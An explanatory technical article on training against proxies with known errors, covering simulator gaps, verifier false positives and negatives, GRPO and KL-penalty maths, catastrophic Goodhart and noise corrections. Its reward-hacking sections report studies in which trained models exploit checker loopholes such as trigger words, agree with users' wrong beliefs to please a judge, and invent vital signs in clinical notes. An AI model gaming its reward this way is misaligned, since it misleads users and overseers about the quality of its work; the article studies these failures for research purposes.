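# Training against a simulator or reward with known but uncorrected errors

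## What does it mean to train against a proxy with known errors?

Machine-learning systems often learn from a stand-in for what their designers care about. A robot arm practises in a physics simulator before it touches a real object. A language model learns mathematics from the grades of a program that compares its final answers with an answer key. The stand-in is the *proxy*, and what it stands for (the real environment, or the reward the designer intends) is the *target*. No proxy matches its target exactly, and its builders usually know some of its errors. They train on it anyway, often for good reasons, and the problem is then to keep the known errors out of the trained system.

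When the proxy is a reward, a number that scores what the learner did, the relation is a sum:

R(x, y) = T(x, y) + ε(x, y; ν)

R is the proxy reward and T the target reward. The input x is what the learner received, such as a question, and y is what it produced. The error ε can depend on both, and also on ν (the Greek letter nu), a quantity that sets how large the error is. Statisticians and physicists call ν a *nuisance parameter*: nobody wants to know it for its own sake, but it affects the result. (Some authors put the error on the other side. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write true utility as learned reward plus error, which flips the sign.)

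A simulator's errors are in its physics rather than its scoring, but they affect the scores a control rule gets, so the same sum applies. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the "reality gap", the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the "performance gap", the difference between a given control rule's performance in the two. If R is the score in simulation and T is the score in the real world, ε is the signed performance gap.

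### Three running examples

The first example comes from particle physics. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 280 million simulated proton collisions, some of which produce a Higgs boson that decays into two tau particles. The task is to estimate how many Higgs events a dataset contains, relative to the number standard theory predicts. The detector's calibration is slightly uncertain, so the measured momentum of a tau that decays into hadrons (particles made of quarks) is multiplied by an unknown factor α, the *tau energy scale*. Physicists estimate that α is 1, with a spread of 0.01.

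Setting α to 1.01 raises the momentum of a 40 GeV tau by 1%, to 40.4 GeV (GeV is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for momentum). Physicists infer the missing momentum by balancing everything visible in the collision, so it shifts by 0.4 GeV in the opposite direction. The selection rule keeps only taus with more than 26 GeV of momentum perpendicular to the beam, so a tau at 25.9 GeV now gets in. Every quantity computed from the tau's momentum or the missing momentum changes too.

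The second example is a robot simulator with the wrong friction. Real friction changes with how fast two surfaces slide against each other, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that such properties are hard to measure and can drift over time. Simulators simplify contact, for instance by treating two surfaces as touching at a single point. A robot hand trained in such a simulator may learn a grip that holds in simulation but slips in the laboratory.

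The third is an answer checker with a loophole. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered a correct checker for arithmetic problems so that it also accepts any output containing a chosen word, such as "Certainly" or "python". Here ε is 1 when the answer is wrong and the word appears, and 0 otherwise. If the loophole is open only some of the time, ν is how often it is open. The example is artificial, and anyone who found such a line in a checker would delete it. But language models used as judges have similar loopholes that can't be removed by deleting a line. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that some judges approve a response consisting only of a colon.

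### Random and systematic error

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and its average is usually assumed to be zero. An error in the tau energy scale is systematic because the scale has one value for the whole dataset, so ten times as many collisions would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong answer.

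For a system that learns from rewards, a slightly different distinction, between random and systematic errors, matters more. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when, given the true reward, it does not depend on the question or the output. The standard model is a checker that flips a coin. A *systematic error* depends on the question and the output. A random error keeps the same rate throughout training, but the rate of a systematic error can change because the learner may come to produce or avoid the outputs that trigger it.

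The two definitions differ slightly. A checker that rejects one in five correct answers at random has an average error of −0.2 on correct answers, and repeating the check does not bring that average to zero. The error still counts as random for a learner, because writing a correct answer differently does not change its odds of being rejected. From here on, "random" has this second meaning.

### How much is known about the error

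What a designer can do about ε depends on how much of it they can write down. Three states of knowledge cover most cases.

- They know its form and its size. Someone has read the checker's code and can say, for any output, what the error will be. A weaker version is common too: an audit against trusted answers has measured how often the checker wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects.
- They know its form but not its size. The tau energy scale belongs here: the error is a multiplication, by a factor somewhere near 1. A probability distribution over ν then describes the ignorance, and a statistician can average over it (*marginalising*) or fit ν together with the quantity of interest (*profiling*).
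- They know it exists but can describe only part of it. Nobody doubts that simulated contact is wrong. A friction coefficient captures some of the error, and no value of that coefficient turns a point contact into a soft fingertip.

Benato and colleagues place their benchmark among the "known unknowns" because each of its six distortions has an exact formula, and they name this as its main limitation. In real experiments, according to *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (2021), systematic uncertainties often involve guesswork, and many nuisance parameters have no strict statistical origin. A physicist may assign such a parameter a spread and treat the parameter like the energy scale, but the spread is then partly subjective.

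Part of an error can also be measured and corrected while the rest remains. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded how a real robot arm moved, then searched for the joint friction, motor inertia and motor delay that made the simulated arm follow the same path. Simulated and real joint angles differed by about 7 degrees (root mean square) with those parameters left at zero, and by under 2 degrees after fitting. The simulator could therefore account for most of the mismatch. The remaining error was small enough for the arm to push a peg into a hole, but it might be too large for a more delicate task.

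### Why known errors stay in place

According to the JCGM vocabulary, a correction can compensate for a known systematic error. This works well for a miscalibrated scale, but in training it often fails, sometimes because there is nothing to correct against. Egashira and colleagues write that a hypothetical perfect verifier is often "too expensive to use or technically infeasible". They could track the true reward in their experiments only because they chose sums that a computer can check. For an essay or a medical answer, the nearest substitute for ground truth is the judgment of a panel of people, who disagree with each other.

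Known errors may also go uncorrected because fixing them would take too much computation. Benato and colleagues used simple simulation software, and it still took 1.8 million processor-core hours. A proper physics measurement would need software that is several orders of magnitude slower and produces only marginally different data. In robotics, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on dexterous grasping, lists varying friction among the things that most simulation engines sacrifice to keep computation reasonable. Aljalbout and colleagues call perfect fidelity computationally infeasible in realistic settings, but also unnecessary if the learned behaviour tolerates the difference between simulation and reality.

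The third reason, which is less obvious and causes more trouble, is that a correction is fitted to one set of cases and training changes the cases. Liu and colleagues write that a learned reward may be accurate on the responses people originally judged, while the trained model produces responses that were rare or absent among them. Accuracy on the original responses doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. An error rate measured before training can therefore be wrong by the end of it.

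### Learning from simulated data

Particle physicists mostly use a *classifier*, a network that takes the measurements of one collision and returns a number c between 0 and 1. They train it on simulated events, where the label (Higgs or background) is known because the simulator produced it, and then apply it to real events that carry no label. Dorigo and de Castro Manzano (2020), in *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics*, explain what such a network learns. With equal numbers of signal and background events in training,

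c / (1 − c) ≈ p(x | signal, ν) / p(x | background, ν)

where p is the probability density of the measurements x. An output of 0.8 means that these measurements are about four times as likely from a Higgs event as from background.

The ratio depends on the nuisance parameter ν, so there is no single best classifier unless one fixes ν or averages over it. According to *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015), the usual practice at the time was to train at one nominal value of ν and deal with the uncertainty afterwards.

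A toy model in Dorigo and de Castro Manzano's review shows how a wrong simulation parameter can distort a measurement. Each event has a score x between 0 and 1, and the background's density is proportional to exp(−αx), where α is an uncertain slope. If the analyst assumes α = 1.5 and keeps every event scoring above 0.5, the model's formulas predict that 32% of the background will pass. The fraction is actually 38% if the true α is 1.0, and 27% if it is 2.0. An analyst who expected 32% would overestimate the signal in the first case and underestimate it in the second. Generating more simulated events at α = 1.5 would not reduce this error.

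### Learning from rewards

Robots and language models more often learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do, written π(y | x), the probability of producing y given x. Unlike the classifier, the policy generates its own training data, so an error in the proxy can grow during training.

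A language model's reward usually comes from a reward model or a verifier. A *reward model* is a network trained on human or AI judgements. Commonly, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to score answers so that the probability of preferring the first is σ(difference in scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). An answer that scores one point higher than another is predicted to win 73% of comparisons between them. A *verifier* is an automatic checker that gives 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers into those that compare a final answer with a key, those that run the output (for example, a program against its tests) and those that are language models.

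*Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, is one widely used way of turning such rewards into training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and by Gupta and Joshi's account it now underpins most open reasoning models, together with verifiers. For each question:

1. The model writes a group of answers. The DeepSeekMath team used 64.
2. The verifier or reward model scores each one.
3. Each answer receives an *advantage*: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
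4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each step and charges a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how good an average answer would be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory.

The loophole in the keyword checker changes the advantages this arithmetic produces. In a group of eight answers with two correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If one of the wrong answers contains the magic word, three answers pass and each gets +1.29. Training now encourages that wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones, whose advantage has shrunk by about a quarter. If all eight contain the word, every reward is the same, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

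### What the KL penalty does

The penalty for drifting is a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the outputs the policy produces, of log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the reference policy, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In the standard formulation, training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence. That problem has an exact solution:

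π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by β, with Z(x) making the probabilities add up to 1. β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. When β is very large, the policy stays close to the reference. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs among those the reference could produce.

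Substituting R = T + ε into this formula splits the weight into exp(T/β) times exp(ε/β). The error therefore multiplies an output's weight, and a small β magnifies it just as it magnifies the true reward. The error does harm only when it differs between answers to the same question, because an error that is the same for every answer cancels when the weight is divided by Z(x), and GRPO also removes it by subtracting the group average.

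With the keyword checker, changing β alone can't raise the ratio of correct answers to false passes. Suppose the reference model answers a hard question correctly 0.1% of the time and gives a wrong answer containing the keyword 1% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy barely changes, giving about 0.3% correct answers and 2.7% false passes. At β = 0.1, it gives 9% correct answers and 91% false passes. In both cases there are about ten false passes for every correct answer, as in the reference model, because both kinds of answer earn a reward of 1. The penalty only controls how far the policy moves towards answers the checker accepts.

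GRPO's final policy does not follow this formula exactly. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that dividing by the standard deviation and GRPO's form of penalty both change the policy that training settles on. Undoing both changes restores the exponential form. They also point out that the final policy may depend mostly on the reward and little on the reference model at β = 0.04, the value the DeepSeekMath team used and the default at the time in a popular training library.

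## Which known errors does training exploit?

In the KL-regularised optimum, an error ε multiplies an output's weight by exp(ε/β), so the harm it does depends on which outputs have the error and how far the policy can move towards them. Audits usually report the average error over a fixed set of outputs, which can be tiny for a very harmful error and large for a harmless one.

### How a 1% error takes over

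Suppose 1% of the reference model's outputs contain a trigger, say a flattering opening line, that earns one extra unit of proxy reward. Apart from that, all outputs are equally good. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a triggered output by exp(1/β), so the share of triggered outputs after training is

0.01·exp(1/β) / (0.99 + 0.01·exp(1/β))

This comes to 2.7% at β = 1, about half at β = 0.22, and 99.5% at β = 0.1. The average error before training was 0.01 units. An error of 0.5 units on every output would be fifty times larger on average but would have no effect, because it cancels.

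Training can favor triggered outputs even if the trigger makes them worse. If their true reward is half a unit lower, their proxy reward is still half a unit higher, and at β = 0.1 their share reaches 60%.

True quality can improve at first, which hides the error in the proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common (49% each) and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has quality 0.4. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks informative on the reference model's outputs, but it gives the worst output the highest score. With these numbers, the KL formula gives an average true quality of 0.74 before training, 0.85 at β = 0.02 and 0.55 at β = 0.005. As β approaches zero, quality falls to 0.4.

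Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, computed the same effect for a real model and judge. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could apply the KL formula exactly. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% of the time after it, at a KL weight of 0.25. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

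Their second experiment shows how an audit can miss the error. The task was to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor's appointments, and the judge gave credit for documented vital signs, including invented ones. Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. A stronger model labelled eight notes, and the researchers used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions, then trained against the revised judge. When the eight notes came from the untrained model, they rarely revealed the flaw, and the share of such notes rose to 19.8% after training. When the eight notes came instead from a distribution weighted towards what a judge-optimised model would write, the share fell to 1.0%. A limitation is that no physicians checked the notes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally, from theory, that errors in the high-reward region dominate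 the effect of a misspecified reward.

### Random errors and the index J

A random error gives the policy nothing to exploit, but it does weaken the signal, by an amount that is easy to derive.

Let FPR be the false-positive rate, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and FNR the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

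J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call this *Youden's index*, or J. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If r* is the correct reward (1 or 0), the average reward is FPR + J·r*. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant FPR and leaves the true signal multiplied by J. A checker with a 20% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate keeps 70% of the signal.

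GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over the course of training. Let p be the share of wrong answers the model gives to some question. The average reward is q = (1 − FNR) − J·p, its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)), and the average advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by J/σ. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the update becomes

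dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is below zero, they take over. At exactly zero there is no drift either way, and Rad and colleagues call this boundary a phase transition. The factor p²(1 − p)² also means that learning is slow on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and can't start at all if it never answers correctly.

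The paper concludes from this that the errors slow training but don't change where it ends. With J = 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps.

They tested the prediction on Python programming problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, it solved 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. The change of direction at zero is clear, but the evidence for "same fate" is weaker because the noisy runs were still behind the run with correct verdicts when training stopped.

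Even for random errors, J alone doesn't determine how well training works. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. The equation accounts for this difference through σ. If 87% of answers are wrong, a checker that rejects every wrong answer but also rejects 70% of correct ones gives J/σ ≈ 1.56. One that accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones gives 0.68, so learning should start less than half as fast. When correct answers are rare, a pass from the second checker is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Once most answers are correct, the second checker has the advantage, so false positives do more harm than false negatives mainly on hard questions.

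A KL penalty also changes the conclusion, because the share of wrong answers then settles between zero and its value in the reference model, at a point that depends on J. With the penalty, random noise therefore lowers final accuracy no matter how long training lasts.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Rad and colleagues held the error rates constant, so J did not change. A systematic error can change J during training. As a model learns to put a magic word into its wrong answers, J falls towards 0, and a checker that was nearly perfect at the start eventually stops separating right answers from wrong ones.

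Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions and four answers to each. They built one error at a time into a correct checker:

- random flips, at rates of 20% and 50%, of either correct or wrong verdicts;
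- systematic false negatives, which rejected correct answers because of their formatting, or because they were in English;
- systematic false positives, which accepted any answer within a set relative distance of the true one, or any answer containing a chosen word.

They then tested the trained models on 500 fresh questions. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that are correct.

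| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
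| Rejects answers without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay, meaning that learning was slower but ended near the error-free result, though OLMo fell noticeably short in a couple of cases. Even the checker that rejected every correct answer in English, with a false-negative rate that started close to 1, only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified. A policy can avoid false negatives by changing its style, but it must still answer correctly to earn the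 reward.

Accepting near misses led to a *plateau*. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so most advantages were zero and learning stalled. The "Certainly" trigger also produced a plateau, while "python" produced *collapse*, in which true accuracy falls during training.

The initial error rate did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues cut the near-miss interval in half, so that the checker accepted only answers on one side of the truth. The new checker made strictly fewer errors at the start, yet the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided interval rewards consistent over- or underestimation.

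The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it was unharmed by that loophole.

### Why one word is worse than another

Both words earned the same reward, but the models trained with them behaved differently. The model trained with the "Certainly" loophole opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while the model trained with "python" wrote something like a program, which it could not run, and then gave an arbitrary number as the answer.

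Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

Here A* is the advantage an output would receive from a correct checker. C(t), the conditional advantage, is positive if outputs containing the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. Gupta and Joshi summarise the result by saying that the drop in accuracy follows the product of C(t) and how often the model produces the trigger before training. If training simply reweighted whole outputs, this product would be the initial rate at which training with a correct checker changed the share of outputs containing the trigger.

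To test the idea, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo repeatedly with different three-word phrases as the trigger. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

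The two phrases with positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, because the model learned them along with correct reasoning. "Reason step by" was frequent and came with bad answers, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" came with answers that were about as bad, but it was half as common and disappeared during training.

These cases also show that the product of frequency and conditional advantage can't serve as a single score. It is −0.017 for the worst outcome, −0.008 for the best, and positive for both plateaus. Treating the two factors separately is safer. The sign of the conditional advantage separates plateau from collapse, and for a harmful trigger, frequency determines whether it spreads at all.

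The KL formula alone would not predict that "let me verify" becomes less common, since a wrong answer containing the phrase earns the same reward as a correct one. The formula treats each output separately, but a network learns patterns that many outputs share, and the patterns that produce correct answers may have displaced the phrase.

A loophole is much less dangerous if it works only some of the time. When wrong answers containing "python" were rewarded 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the loophole and learned almost normally. Such an answer then earns an average reward of 0.5, so a model that can find correct answers does better by giving them.

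Occasionally using a correct checker also helped. With one at every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Checkers in actual use

Nobody plants the errors in ordinary checkers. Whether a checker more often rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones depends on what it checks. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct ones. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Unit tests more often err by accepting incorrect code, because they don't cover every case.

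Language models used as judges also tend to accept wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If the errors were random, training would work with either checker and would only be slower with the language model.

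Language models used as judges make systematic errors. Under adversarial probing, average false-positive rates reached 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Policies learn to exploit such weaknesses during training without being shown them. In one experiment, five of ten training runs against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts collapsed. In another, 94% of the trained policy's outputs were of a kind that fooled the judge.

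A weakness does much less damage if the policy can't reach it or has no reason to. Gupta and Joshi describe leaky tests for programming exercises that inflated the reward during training but left accuracy on held-out tests unchanged. The amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps. In an experiment with eight biases deliberately added to judges, policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Biases less entangled with the task took longer to find.

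Error rates can also change during training. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. When a model used its own majority vote as the answer key, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi treat this drift as a hypothesis for checkers that have a trusted answer key, because the main evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning and from a checker without a key.

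### Conflicting results

Some researchers conclude that imperfect checkers are good enough, and others that noisy rewards are destructive. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the kind of error they studied.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, the model learned nothing, as expected when J = 0. Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes, so the errors systematically rewarded wrong answers the model was inclined to give. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, by up to 9.8 points.

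El Mansouri and colleagues found that purely random flips caused losses of up to 30.7 points. This does not necessarily contradict Rad and colleagues' "rate, not fate", because their analysis allows a lower endpoint when training runs for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty, as it did here. El Mansouri and colleagues had also switched off the usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

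Other results don't fit this pattern. A Llama model collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of rewards, although J was 0.4. Completely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, although there should be no gain at J = 0. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved. It may have memorised parts of the test, or the limit on update size may have amplified reasoning habits it already had. The result is a problem for the whole field because 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model.

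### Why the tail of the error matters

A verifier's error can never exceed 1, but a reward model's error can be arbitrarily large when its score has no upper limit, which is often the case. The rarest and largest errors may then matter most.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty protects against such errors depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly large values become rare. A tail is heavy if, as t grows, the probability that the error exceeds t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0.

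Their central theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards. For any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The proof constructs one:

1. Pick a very high reward t.
2. Raise the probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, and scale down everything else slightly.
3. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the outputs now score more than t.
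4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose a policy gains about c = 1 unit of reward by giving probability c/t to outputs whose reward exceeds t = 1,000, and let P(t) be the reference model's probability of producing such outputs. If P(t) = 1/t³, a heavy tail, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.013. If P(t) = exp(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence is about 0.99. Raising t to a million cuts the first figure to about 0.00003 and leaves the second near 1. With a heavy tail, then, a policy can gain a unit of reward from extremely rare outputs while staying almost identical to the reference model. If the error has a heavy tail and true quality has a light one, such a policy is no better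 than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

For light-tailed errors, they prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit. Independence is a strong condition, though. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among mediocre outputs. Selecting for ever higher scores then does not improve quality, because the highest scores come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

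Current reward models seem to avoid the heavy-tail problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found that the score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched automatically for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best find 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 units of reward, with a large KL divergence of 13 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rare extremes. If the tails are light, observed reward hacking probably comes from errors that depend on quality.

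*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the tail of true quality with the tail of the proxy's error. If true quality has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier by comparison, further optimisation becomes useless, then harmful. This is a rule of thumb, because the results cover particular families of distributions.

One remedy is to cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort the goal: a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to care about enormous losses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the penalty instead. They replace the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1:

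D_α = log(average of (π/π₀)^(α−1)) / (α − 1)

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ over the policy's outputs, so a huge ratio on a few outputs adds little to it. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio, so the same change increases it much more. In the heavy-tailed example with t = 1,000, the Rényi divergence at α = 2 is about 6.9, against 0.013 for KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails that shrink faster than any power of t.

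Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and made the reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. They used a stronger reward model to represent the true goal. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave steadier results. Because the researchers had to create the heavy tails themselves, the experiment is a stress test and not evidence that today's reward models have this problem.

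Their penalty also does nothing about the "python" kind of error. When a correct answer and a false pass both earn a reward of 1, their probabilities grow by the same factor, as they do under a KL penalty.

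## Can known error rates be used to correct the reward?

Random errors are the easiest to correct. Suppose an audit finds that a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, and that its mistakes depend on nothing else about the answer. Each verdict is still unreliable, but simple algebra with these two rates can remove the bias from the average over many verdicts.

The idea comes from supervised learning. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed that anyone who knows how often noise flips each class of label can rewrite a training loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on the true labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) applied the same reasoning to rewards in control tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues,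 2025) applied it to language models and added a second correction.

### Backward and forward correction

Call the false-positive rate ρ0 and the false-negative rate ρ1. The observed reward r then averages ρ0 + J·r*, as before, and the *backward correction* solves this for r*, the correct reward:

corrected reward = (r − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 9/7 (about 1.29), and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −1/7 (about −0.14). On average, these match the rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one that a perfect checker would give. The checker accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so the average reward for a correct answer is 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1. It accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, so the average for a wrong answer is 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.

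The *forward correction* changes the gradient instead. Each sampled answer contributes a vector G, the direction in which to move the network's parameters to make that answer more likely. Ordinary training multiplies G by the reward. The forward correction multiplies it by ρ1 if the checker accepts the answer and by ρ1 − 1 if the checker rejects it, here 0.2 and −0.8. The multiplier then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one.

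Correct answers get no push, but pushing wrong answers down by 0.7 has the same expected effect as pushing correct ones up by 0.7. This is because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so G averages zero over the policy's outputs. The forward correction doesn't need ρ0, which affects only the size of the expected update.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Average, correct answer | Average, wrong answer |
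|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

### Why the correction may change nothing

The forward weight is the observed reward minus 0.8. The backward correction subtracts 0.1 from the observed reward and divides the result by 0.7. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because G averages zero. So the forward correction has the same expected update as no correction, even with the wrong value for ρ1. The backward correction multiplies the expected update by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

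A designer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate by 43% and lowering the KL weight β by 30%. The learning-rate part matters little in practice, because the experiments below used the optimiser AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so largely ignores their overall scale. The main effect is therefore a weaker KL penalty.

Standard GRPO removes even this difference in scale, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts two answers out of five, the accepted answers get an advantage of +1.22 and the others get −0.82, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14.

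Cai and colleagues accept this algebra in the revised version of their paper and respond by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly moving scale. For the forward correction, they subtract nothing by default, since subtracting the group average would undo the correction. They argue that the constant still matters in real training, where batches are finite and the algorithm limits the size of each update.

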